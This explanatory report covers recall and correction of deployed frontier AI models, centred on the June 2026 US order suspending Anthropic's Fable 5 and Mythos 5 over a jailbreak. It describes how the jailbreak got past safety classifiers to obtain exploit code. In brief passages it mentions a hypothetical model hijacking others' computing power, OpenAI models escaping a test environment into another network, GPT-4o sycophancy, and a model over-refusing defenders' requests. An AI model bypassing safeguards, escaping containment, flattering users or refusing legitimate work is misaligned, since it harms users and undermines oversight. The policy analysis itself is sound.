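# Recall standards for deployed frontier AI models and their effect on the pace of releases

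## What does recalling an AI model mean?

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude family of AI models, to bar foreign nationals from two models it had launched three days earlier, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company wrote that the government had given it evidence of only one potential jailbreak, and that it was narrow. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Anthropic objected to recalling a widely used product on that basis, and added that the same standard, applied to every company, "would essentially halt all new model deployments for all frontier model providers". A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at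 the time. Anthropic's claim is hard to test, partly because the government's letter, by the company's account, gave no details of the security concern behind the order, so nobody outside the government could tell from it what standard had been applied.

### Hosted models and open weights

Physically, a model is a set of files containing its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns a request into an answer. The developer (the company that trains the model and controls access to it) normally keeps these files on servers it owns or rents. People send requests to those servers over the internet and receive only the answers, not the files. A model offered this way is called a hosted model.

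Anthropic offered Fable 5 in its own apps, including the chat service Claude.ai and the programming tool Claude Code, and through an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model directly. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), customers could also use it through the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. AWS (2026) announced access through two services, Amazon Bedrock and Claude Platform on AWS.

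All these routes end at machines that the developer or one of its resellers controls. When the model is switched off, those machines stop answering requests for it, and customers have nothing to send back. Anthropic received the June order at 5:21 pm Eastern time. Its status log, copied by the outage tracker IsDown (2026), lists the suspension at 00:50 UTC, about three and a half hours later. AWS told its customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions, according to a notice preserved in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). Anthropic warned programmers that new sessions would open on another model, that sessions already running on Fable 5 would end in an error and that API requests for it would fail, according to am.ee's Estonian news report *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026). The order did not apply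 to any other Claude model.

Recalling a model is a little harder when resellers offer it, because the developer has to rely on them to act. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a plan for dealing with models that turn out to be dangerous after release, advises developers to track which outside companies have full access to a model and where it runs. It also recommends customer contracts that give the developer the right to cut off access.

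A developer cannot fully recall an open-weight model, one whose files it has published for anyone to download. People who have the files can run the model on their own hardware, copy it and pass it on. Their requests don't go through the developer's machines, so the developer cannot cut off their access. It can take down the download page and ask hosting companies to stop offering the model, but the copies already in circulation stay in use. O'Brien and colleagues leave open models out of their plan because the restrictions they propose are "largely unenforceable" for such models.

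Leaking a model's weights has the same effect as publishing them. In one hypothetical scenario, the weights of one company's model leak, and people use the leaked copy to develop attacks that defeat the filters on a second company's hosted model. The second company withdraws its own model because it cannot withdraw the leaked one.

For open weights, the last effective decision comes before release. A recall rule can work only for developers that host their models, and requiring every deployed model to be recallable would amount to a ban on publishing weights.

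### Recall, restriction and release cadence

A deployed model is one that people outside the developer can use through an app, an API or downloaded weights. A recall takes such a model out of use for all or most users because of a safety or security concern. A government may order a recall, or the developer may decide on one alone. A restriction keeps the model available but limits who may use it or for what. Most of the measures that O'Brien and colleagues list are restrictions: blocking particular users, capping how often people can send requests, filtering or removing capabilities, and forbidding certain applications. Recalls fall under their last category, shutdown.

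Whether an order is a restriction or a recall depends on its effect as much as its wording. The June order was worded as a restriction, since it covered only foreign nationals. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so in practice it became a recall.

Developers recalled models well before 2026. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay within 16 hours because of toxic output, and Meta pulled Galactica after three days because it made things up. O'Brien and colleagues, who cite both, point out that neither had been available long enough for many other products to depend on it. They worry that developers will hesitate more to recall models once they are built into other companies' software.

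A cancelled launch is not a recall, because outside users never had the model. The routine retirement of an old model is not a recall either, because the developer withdraws it after a newer one replaces it or because it costs too much to run, not because of a safety finding. A pause in training also doesn't count, since it stops work on an unfinished model and leaves deployed models running.

One discovery can lead a developer to take several measures at once. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a model with internet access that hijacks other users' requests to gain computing power for a task of its own. The developer recalls the model by shutting it down. It also cancels planned fine-tuning runs (further training of an existing model) and urges the rest of the industry not to release any new model trained with more than 70% as much computing power until someone has designed a test for the behaviour.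 Of these measures, only the cancelled runs and the industry-wide freeze delay future models.

The pace of releases, or release cadence, is how often developers release new frontier models, measured by the interval between releases. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and its successor, Fable 5.1, roughly three months later, in September, according to the date on Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026). The general public couldn't use Fable 5 for nearly three weeks of that interval, but the release dates don't show this. They also can't show whether Fable 5.1 would have come sooner without the suspension. A recall may disrupt users considerably without changing the cadence. It slows releases only if it makes developers hold back later models, perhaps because they fear another recall or because the staff who would launch the new model are busy repairing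 the old one.

Counting releases also requires deciding how to treat partial ones. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5, with fewer, went to a small group of vetted organisations that defend computer systems. If a developer responded to strict recall rules by serving such a group first and the public six months later, its pace would slow by a count of public releases but not by a count of first releases.

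### Safeguards and jailbreaks

The June finding concerned a gap in Fable 5's safeguards, which work in layers. Anthropic first trains the model to decline dangerous requests (refusal training). It then adds safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those they classify as dangerous. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, as Anthropic explained at launch in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic also monitors past use for patterns of abuse. It made customers accept 30-day retention of their data for this purpose, which it said came at some commercial cost. Anthropic expects each layer to fail sometimes and relies on the combination, an approach security engineers call defence in depth.

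Classifiers sometimes block harmless requests and sometimes allow harmful ones, and the developer chooses which mistake to prefer. Some requests are ambiguous, such as searching software for security flaws, which both defenders and attackers do. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block harmful and ambiguous requests, along with some that are probably harmless, which it calls the safety margin. A wider margin lets fewer dangerous requests through but blocks ordinary programmers more often. Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much wider than in any earlier launch. It reported at launch that the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average, counting both justified and mistaken blocks.

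Because of the margin, a jailbreak can get past a classifier without obtaining anything dangerous. Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it reaches only into the margin and obtains an answer that would very probably have hurt nobody. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour. Developers most fear a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviours, such as a wide range of cyberattack tasks. Anthropic classed the June finding as minor, but it was judging its own product, and developers had no agreed severity scale against which anyone could check that judgement.

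The prediction of a halt follows from this account. Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently build a model that resists every jailbreak, and it says that non-universal jailbreaks can defeat every safeguard in the industry. If that is right, a rule that requires a recall whenever someone demonstrates a non-universal jailbreak will eventually require the recall of every hosted frontier model.

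It is less certain that this would lead to the halt Anthropic described. A classifier is separate from the model's weights, so a developer can retrain the classifier and return the same model to service, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 within three weeks. If a rule allowed models to return after such a repair, it would cause interruptions, possibly frequent and expensive ones. Requiring proof that no jailbreak remained would come much closer to a halt because, in Anthropic's view, nobody could prove this.

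### The six parts of a recall standard

A recall criterion states which finding about a deployed model requires a recall or restriction, and what the developer must show to end it. A complete recall standard also states how good the evidence has to be, who decides, how quickly, and which users lose access. Two rules with the same trigger can therefore have very different effects. O'Brien and colleagues give a short worked example based on the threat that a model makes biological weapons easier to design. It covers about half of these six parts.

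| Part | What it has to settle | The biological weapons example in O'Brien and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Which finding starts the process | Someone uses the model to design a dangerous new pathogen, or a harmless agent that calls for similar abilities |
| Standard of evidence | How firmly someone must establish the finding, and who may check it | "Demonstrable evidence", with no further definition |
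| Decision-maker | Who may order the recall | An emergency meeting, whose members the developer chooses |
| Deadline | How much time may pass before the decision and before the switch-off | None |
| Scope | Which models, users and uses the order covers | Everyone except safety-critical customers; the rest go back to the previous model |
| Condition for return | What the developer must show, and to whom | The developer has closed the gap or removed the capability |

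The gaps are understandable in a general plan that leaves the details to each developer, but they would cause more trouble in an industry-wide rule, where the parties have reason to disagree. For example, Anthropic complained in June that the government had given it only a verbal account of the jailbreak. A standard of evidence would settle whether a verbal account is enough, whether the developer may see the demonstration and try to reproduce it, and whether the accuser must show a capability gain, meaning something the jailbreak gives an attacker beyond the tools already available.

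O'Brien and colleagues set out options for who decides to recall a model, but they don't recommend a particular division of authority. A developer can let software cut off access automatically where a human would be too slow. It can also give many people the power to pull a model, as Toyota did with a cord that lets any worker stop the production line. Giving more people this power makes it less likely that a real danger goes unanswered, but more likely that someone pulls a model unnecessarily.

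An order that takes effect immediately tends to restrict more access than its text requires, because the developer can only use the controls it already has. With a few days' notice, Anthropic might have found a way to check nationality, and the June order might have restricted only what its text required. But a few days may be too long when attackers are already exploiting a jailbreak.

The condition for returning a recalled model to release probably matters most to the pace of releases, and in June it was at first very loose. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the safety issue, after which the controls would be lifted and Fable would return to general release (InfoQ, 2026). In the message as InfoQ quoted it, he didn't name a test or anyone to run one. O'Brien and colleagues would require far more, including extensive testing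 before redeployment, ideally with outside auditors and red teams (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses), and an "extremely high bar" for any model demonstrably capable of catastrophic failure. A developer facing the looser condition can plan to be without the model for weeks, but under the stricter one it may never be able to redeploy the model and would have to consider that risk before every launch.

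## What happened when Claude Fable 5 was withdrawn in June 2026?

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, it was already in two disputes with the US government. One was about military use. Anthropic wanted its contract with the Defense Department to rule out domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The department had labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic was challenging that label in court.

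The other dispute was about who could use Mythos. In April, Anthropic had released an earlier version only to selected organisations, under Project Glasswing, so that they could repair flaws in their own software before attackers found them. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) relays Washington Post reporting that officials approved a list of 111 further organisations and then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. One of the additions was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials thought might be linked to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a global telecommunications firm once the government asked. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence service, was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 launched.

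The government nevertheless let the launch go ahead. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had informed officials of the planned date several times and that none had objected. Anthropic says the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch.

### From the Amazon report to the order

Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and resells its models. In the days after the launch, Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's later description of their report, the researchers prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

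Amazon notified Anthropic of the finding. On Thursday, 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it to White House officials on a call about an unrelated matter, and they urged him to take it to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Herrera and Nolan cite two sources familiar with Amazon who say Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the cyber abilities of frontier models from all developers.

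At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). It is unclear whether they had reproduced the jailbreak themselves. Axios mentions only the calls, but Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) reports that Amazon and five other companies found the workaround. Six independent confirmations would make the government's case considerably stronger than one report would.

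Accounts of Friday, 12 June, differ on whether Anthropic had a real chance to fix the fault. Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) reports that senior officials spent 24 hours trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model voluntarily. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), the White House adviser David Sacks wrote that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei declined.

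Sources on Anthropic's side gave a different account. One at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 pm Eastern time and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, without describing the threat. Another source close to the company told Fox Business that Anthropic never refused to fix anything. Both sides agree that Anthropic argued the jailbreak was minor. If the 90-minute deadline is accurate, Anthropic could have promised a fix but could hardly have trained and tested one, so pausing access was the only complete remedy it could deliver in time.

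Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the formal letter that afternoon. He required Anthropic, "until further notice", to obtain a licence before making either model available to any foreign national anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties for non-compliance, according to Bloomberg's account of the text in Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Lutnick cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence, but didn't explain why these two models needed controls.

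US export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export"). Blocking connections from abroad would not have satisfied the order, because it also covered foreign nationals in the United States, such as a French engineer working in Chicago, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell such people from American users, so it switched the models off for everyone. Vetted organisations that were using Mythos 5 to defend their systems also lost access, although the reported jailbreak concerned the safeguards on Fable 5. Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the ban on foreign staff could also shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

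### The negotiations and the return

Anthropic's senior technical staff reached Washington by Sunday, 14 June. On Monday they met government researchers at the Commerce Department, including staff of its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models. The talks ended without an agreement. Officials still believed that users could disable some of Fable 5's guardrails and use Mythos's stronger cyber abilities, according to WIRED's *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude Fable 5* (2026).

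Accounts differ on what Anthropic had to do to end the suspension. A US official told the Financial Times that patching the jailbreak could resolve the standoff (reported in The Irish Times, *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*, 2026). But Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts in which officials insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass, and they note that many security experts know of no way to build them. Anthropic could patch the jailbreak in weeks, but it might never have been able to build such guardrails.

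Anthropic and the Commerce Department both date the end of the controls to 30 June. Some accounts wrongly date the models' return to 18 June. Herrera and Nolan reported that evening that both models were still offline, and Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter of the same date from four members of the House of Representatives, refers to the "continued unavailability" of the model. The mistake may come from the length of the dispute, which Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) calls an "18-day standoff".

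Mythos 5 came back first. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on 26 June Lutnick removed the licence requirement for a list of named organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign employees. The list contained more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Lutnick left the controls on Fable 5 unchanged and reserved the right to alter the list at any time. Restoring the model with fewer safeguards first makes sense if the main worry was who had access, since the government knew who the Mythos 5 users were but could not know who was using Fable 5.

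On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, citing an evaluation of the "diversion risks" they now presented, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In export control, diversion means goods or technology reaching people who should not have them. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide in its own products on 1 July, and the cloud resellers were to follow. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved US organisations while Anthropic negotiated access for its other partners.

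### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

Anthropic's main evidence is a comparison with weaker models. It gave other models the task from the Amazon report and found that many of them, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Amazon's researchers had obtained exploit code for only one vulnerability, and every model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration. It lists eight, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed no ability unique to Mythos and had unlocked only routine defensive work that its classifiers block as a precaution.

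One outside expert, Katie Moussouris, agreed after reading the Amazon report, which Anthropic had given her. Moussouris, chief executive of the security company Luta Security, told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to the report's contents. She thought that the researchers had asked questions any defender would ask, and that AI models need to answer them if defenders are to keep up with attackers.

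The comparison is good evidence that the results in the report gave an attacker little or no new capability. It is weaker evidence about the technique itself. Weak models can also find easy vulnerabilities, so a test on those can't show what the technique would produce on a hard target, where a Mythos-class model has an advantage. Settling that would require testing the technique on tasks that only Mythos 5 can do. Anthropic described no such test in its account of 30 June, and the officials who claimed that the jailbreak opened the model's full abilities cited none either.

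The government's strongest argument rests on the underlying model's power. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 runs on the same model, so if its safeguards fail broadly, anyone with an account gets those abilities. Sacks wrote in a post, quoted by Rozenshtein, that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", and he argued that such a bypass was almost certainly serious.

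On 11 June, the day before the order, Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, told a hearing that General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA, had said Mythos broke into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. The break-in was an authorised test in which the testers combined Mythos with other tools, as the journalist who first reported the remark clarified on 21 June, according to Tom's Hardware. On social media, the remark spread as a report that Anthropic's model had hacked the NSA.

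Even in context, Warner's statement supports the claim that an unprotected Mythos would be dangerous in the wrong hands, but it doesn't show whether the Amazon technique removed Fable 5's protection. Straight Arrow News' *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* explains that Warner was arguing for mandatory testing before release. He did not endorse the order, and responded to it by pointing to the administration's quarrel with Anthropic.

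The government can use the same reasoning to answer the charge that it singled out Anthropic. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not pass the bar Mythos had set. If weaker models can produce everything in the Amazon report, this defence requires that the technique also elicit something they can't produce, which is the disputed point.

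A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the jailbreak or pause access instead of dismissing the jailbreak as isolated. Another account, from a person familiar with the matter, is that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos (Albergotti, 2026, *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*). Anthropic replied that officials had not raised Chinese access in the talks about the jailbreak. If that suspicion did drive the order, Anthropic's comparison tests and new classifier did not address it, since neither had anything to do with who was using Mythos.

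CAISI might have been able to settle the technical question. According to Anthropic, the only source for this, CAISI's researchers tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the repair and agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (the Commerce Department's export-control agency), told a House committee that the order rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and not on a phone call. Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI as the part of the department that makes such assessments, according to S&P Global (2026). The two accounts can both be true, since safeguards may be very strong overall and still have a gap, and CAISI may have formed its favourable view only after the order. But that view covers the original safeguards too, so it is harder to see what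 CAISI could have found by 12 June that justified switching off the model.

### The repair and what it cost

To fix the fault, Anthropic trained a new safety classifier to detect the behaviour described in the Amazon report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases and that, in the rest, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The 99% figure covers only this technique and does not measure how well the safeguards resist others.

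The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, which disrupts programmers' work whichever side was right about the jailbreak. Anthropic admits the increase but gives no figure, so nobody outside the company can weigh the disruption against the benefit. If Anthropic is right, the benefit is small, because an attacker can get the same help from several other models, including Opus 4.8, which takes over when Fable 5 is blocked.

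A wide safety margin can also hurt the people it is meant to protect, because it can block defenders' requests. In July OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into another company's network. Five Democratic senators wrote in a letter published in August (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, 2026) that the breached company had to use a Chinese model to investigate because a US frontier model refused too many of its requests. The senators don't name the US model, so the case isn't specific evidence about Fable 5's new classifier.

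Anthropic also made four commitments to the government on 30 June:

- **Early access:** Designated agencies will be able to test models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, before broad release. Anthropic will assign technical staff to work with them.
- **Information sharing:** The company will investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly, notify the government and hand over the new safeguards for independent testing.
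- **Joint research:** Anthropic will set up dedicated teams for shared priorities and provide computing power for government testing.
- **A common standard:** It will work with the government and other developers on a voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

Early access is the commitment most likely to affect release cadence. Testing may not delay a release if agencies do it while Anthropic is still preparing the launch, but if they start only when the model is ready, every day of testing adds to the delay. Anthropic set no limit on how long agencies may take. It also began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a shared scale for the severity of jailbreaks, and said it would set up a team to monitor the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock.

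### Reactions to the order

Few people outside the administration fully supported the order. Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, said the administration was right to treat advanced cyber abilities as a national security matter, but he warned against disadvantaging American companies, allies and the defenders of critical infrastructure. His Democratic counterpart, Bennie Thompson, objected that political appointees were making decisions in place of experts and that companies had to guess how to comply. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator who chairs a subcommittee on cybersecurity, withheld judgement because he had not yet been briefed on the reasoning. CyberScoop's *Lawmakers leery about Trump administration’s Anthropic order* (2026) reported all three responses on 16 June, four days after the order.

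Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that events were proving the Pentagon right to have thrown Anthropic out, Rozenshtein reports. Sacks had insisted that the order had nothing to do with the Pentagon dispute, and Hegseth's comment made that harder to believe. Angus King, an independent senator from Maine, told CyberScoop he was sceptical because of the administration's announced hostility to the company. None of this proves that the order was retaliation, but without published criteria, the government couldn't show that it would have treated another developer the same way.

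Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports criticism of both the government and Anthropic. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, called the order a significant escalation in the politicisation of AI but acknowledged that Anthropic had invited far-reaching controls. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's head of AI research, blamed Amodei's warnings about AI for what had happened. The article also covers the reaction abroad, including that of Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, who wrote that a country dependent on others for its technology can be "unplugged overnight".

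Allied governments also had a practical grievance, since many were using Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical systems when they lost access. A week before the order, the White House had issued a memorandum requiring US security agencies to make sure that no company could cut off an AI system they depended on. Just Security observes that the government then compelled Anthropic to cut off US allies in that way.

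Investors and business customers worried whether they could rely on American models. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) reported that Jim Reid, an economist at Deutsche Bank, wrote that the move was bad news for US technology firms and for anyone assuming very fast adoption of AI if it proved more than temporary. The law firm Mayer Brown told clients in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the step was unprecedented and raised uncertainty for the cloud-computing industry.

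In their August letter, the five senators warned that customers may avoid building US models into critical work and that developers may delay deployment. They added that the share price of one Chinese AI developer roughly doubled after the suspension. The timing alone doesn't show that the suspension caused the rise, and the senators gave no example of a developer delaying a model for fear of a recall.

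At the White House's request, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners on 26 June. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, attributes the request to the model's advanced capabilities. OpenAI said it didn't want such a process to become the long-term default. The Anthropic order may have made the request harder to refuse. When that order came, a person familiar with the matter told Axios that it amounted to a licensing regime and that companies would not defy the White House. In July, Kessler similarly told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit the spread of their models if they did not follow the voluntary review process in the president's executive order of 2 June.

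### The order measured against the six parts

The June order supplied some of the six parts of a complete recall standard, but only for this one case.

| Part | What the government supplied | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | No finding in the letter; officials later cited the jailbreak | A rule on which jailbreaks justify a recall |
| Standard of evidence | A verbal account to Anthropic | A test the evidence had to pass, and a procedure for disputing it |
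| Decision-maker | Lutnick, who signed the letter | A clear record of who assessed the risk, and anyone to appeal to |
| Deadline | 90 minutes by Anthropic's account, then immediate effect | Enough notice for a repair, and a date for reviewing the order |
| Scope | Two named models and all foreign nationals | A practical way to comply without cutting off everyone |
| Condition for return | A procedure for licence applications | The technical result that would end the controls |

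The trigger, the standard of evidence and the condition for return were missing. The other three existed in some form, though Kessler's testimony leaves the decision-maker's role unclear. He said such letters do not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary export licences. Commerce could therefore act within hours, but no other department had to examine the evidence first.

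The official who told Axios about the Mythos bar came closest to stating a trigger, adding that any model at that level or above would have to go through the administration. That rule depends on a model's abilities, whereas Anthropic was objecting to a rule about jailbreaks. The company's prediction that all new deployments would stop is more plausible under a rule about narrow jailbreaks, which could apply to every hosted frontier model. A rule limited to models at the Mythos level or above would have applied only to Anthropic in June and would apply to other developers as they reached that level.

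In their letter of 18 June, the four House members asked about most of the missing parts. They requested the technical evaluations behind the order and the results of testing other models against the same standard. They also asked whether Anthropic had been told the factual basis for the concern and given a chance to remedy it, what criteria had to be met to restore access, and who would decide. They requested answers by 26 June. In August, the five senators were still asking how the administration would distinguish between an isolated jailbreak, a fault that a developer can repair, and a capability too dangerous to allow.

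Other developers will find it hard to learn from the case because no condition was set for Fable 5's return. Between the order and its withdrawal, Anthropic trained a classifier, made its four commitments and spent two weeks in talks with officials. Lutnick wrote on 30 June that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, but he didn't say which of these steps had been necessary. A developer in the same position could take all of them and still not know whether it had done enough.

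## What can a developer do with a deployed model that proves unsafe?

In June 2026, Anthropic could comply with the government's order only by switching off two models for everyone. A developer that prepares in advance has milder options, which O'Brien and colleagues call deployment corrections. These measures restrict a model after release, for some or all of its users or functions. O'Brien and colleagues propose them for dangers that testing before release misses, and for dangers that arise later, when users find ways to make a deployed model more capable than it was at launch.

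### The toolkit, from mildest to strongest

The mildest correction is to block the accounts or internet addresses of the people causing the trouble. This doesn't affect other users, but the developer has to know who its users are. That is hardest with people who reach the model through another company's product, because the other company holds their details. The developer can also keep an allowlist of approved users who retain access when everyone else loses it. An allowlist helps most if the developer draws it up beforehand, because an emergency leaves little time for vetting.

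Another mild measure is to cap how much each user can use the model. O'Brien and colleagues describe a scenario in which a developer raises its cap on requests per hour, making it practical for the first time to run autonomous agents (software that keeps prompting the model until it has finished a task). Attackers then use such agents to destabilise a small country's government. The developer restores the old cap for everyone except customers such as emergency services, and lifts it several months later, after identifying the attackers. A cap is easy to impose, but it only slows attackers, and it slows honest heavy users just as much.

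Limits on uses and features go further. A developer can forbid high-stakes applications, stop the model from browsing the web, stop offering fine-tuning, or shorten the context window (the amount of text the model can take in at once). To enforce a ban on a use, the developer must know its customers and have contracts that let it penalise them. Feature limits are easier to enforce but can break customers' products. If the developer shortens the context window, for instance, every prompt longer than the new limit fails.

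A filter leaves a feature on and blocks only particular answers, such as code that looks like malware, though O'Brien and colleagues count filters among the feature limits. A filter needs a suitable classifier and blocks some answers by mistake, as it did for users after the repair of Fable 5. The developer can also try to train the dangerous ability out of the model, which takes longer and may not work. The most common method is to train the model towards answers that human raters prefer, which makes dangerous answers less likely but does not remove the ability to produce them.

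In a rollback, the developer puts an earlier version back into service. The developer must have kept that version ready to run and must know that it doesn't have the same fault. Users lose the newer version's improvements but still have a working product.

Shutdown is the strongest correction. Its mildest form is taking the model off the market. The developer can also cut power to the machines, destroy the model's files, or bind itself not to bring the model back until independent reviewers approve. To shut a model down quickly, the developer needs control over every means of access to it and someone on duty with the authority to order the shutdown. Software built on the model stops working, which in some industries could cause serious economic harm or even deaths, according to the framework.

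### Four corrections in practice

Google launched an image generator in its Gemini chatbot at the start of February 2024. Users complained that it misrepresented the race of historical figures, and Google had paused the feature by 22 February, according to Morris (2024), in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*. Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, wrote in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had failed to allow for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests. Google turned off only the generation of images of people, and said it would improve this function significantly and test it extensively before turning it back on. The fault was more embarrassing than dangerous, but the case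 shows that a developer can withdraw one function and leave the rest of a product running.

In April 2025 OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The update had made the model sycophantic, so it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), some expert testers had felt before launch that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update because the test scores looked good and the small group of users who tried it liked it, but none of the launch tests measured sycophancy.

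OpenAI completed the release on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday, it had concluded from user feedback and its own monitoring that the model was misbehaving. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with each user's request, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. This took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. Anthropic took far less time to switch off Fable 5, so a rollback, though less disruptive for users, isn't necessarily faster than a shutdown.

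OpenAI didn't say what would allow the withdrawn update to return, but it changed its rules for later updates. It added tests for sycophancy and committed to blocking launches over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when trials with users go well. It also planned an extra trial with volunteers in some cases. These rules apply to every later launch, so they could affect the pace of releases more than the rollback did, although OpenAI didn't estimate how much time they would add.

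xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has had to correct its chatbot Grok repeatedly. After Grok engaged in Holocaust denial in May 2025, xAI blamed an unauthorised change and promised that nobody would be able to alter Grok's prompts without review. Two months later Grok was praising Hitler on the social network X. Senator Hickenlooper's office's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) asked the company which of the promised checks it had introduced.

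xAI traced the July failure to an update that went live at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July and brought back old instructions. One of them told Grok to reply to posts like a human and keep the exchange engaging, which led it to echo extremist posts. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the company as saying that it noticed the replies on the morning of 8 July and began investigating immediately. It disabled the chatbot on X 16 hours after the update, so at around 3 pm. Grok therefore kept posting for at least three hours after xAI knew of the problem. The company removed the instructions, published the new system prompt and had Grok posting again within days.

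The following winter, X users asked Grok to undress people in photographs, including children. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* (2026) describes a study of 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from the week ending 1 January 2026 that found over half the images showed people in minimal clothing. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images.

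xAI responded in two steps. On 9 January it limited Grok's image tools on X to paying subscribers but left them free in the separate Grok app, according to Bloomberg Government's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). That was also the deadline by which Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, had told X to explain how it was protecting users. On 14 January X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing for anyone. It also blocked users from generating such images in places where they are illegal, as DW reported.

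The new limits had gaps. The next morning, the Associated Press found that free users could still reach the editing tool through a button on X and on Grok's own website and app, according to Kurtenbach (2026), in *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal*. Reuters later found that Grok still produced sexualised images even when users said the people shown had not consented, as The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* reports. Ofcom welcomed X's January measures, but its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) still listed the inquiry as open in mid-October.

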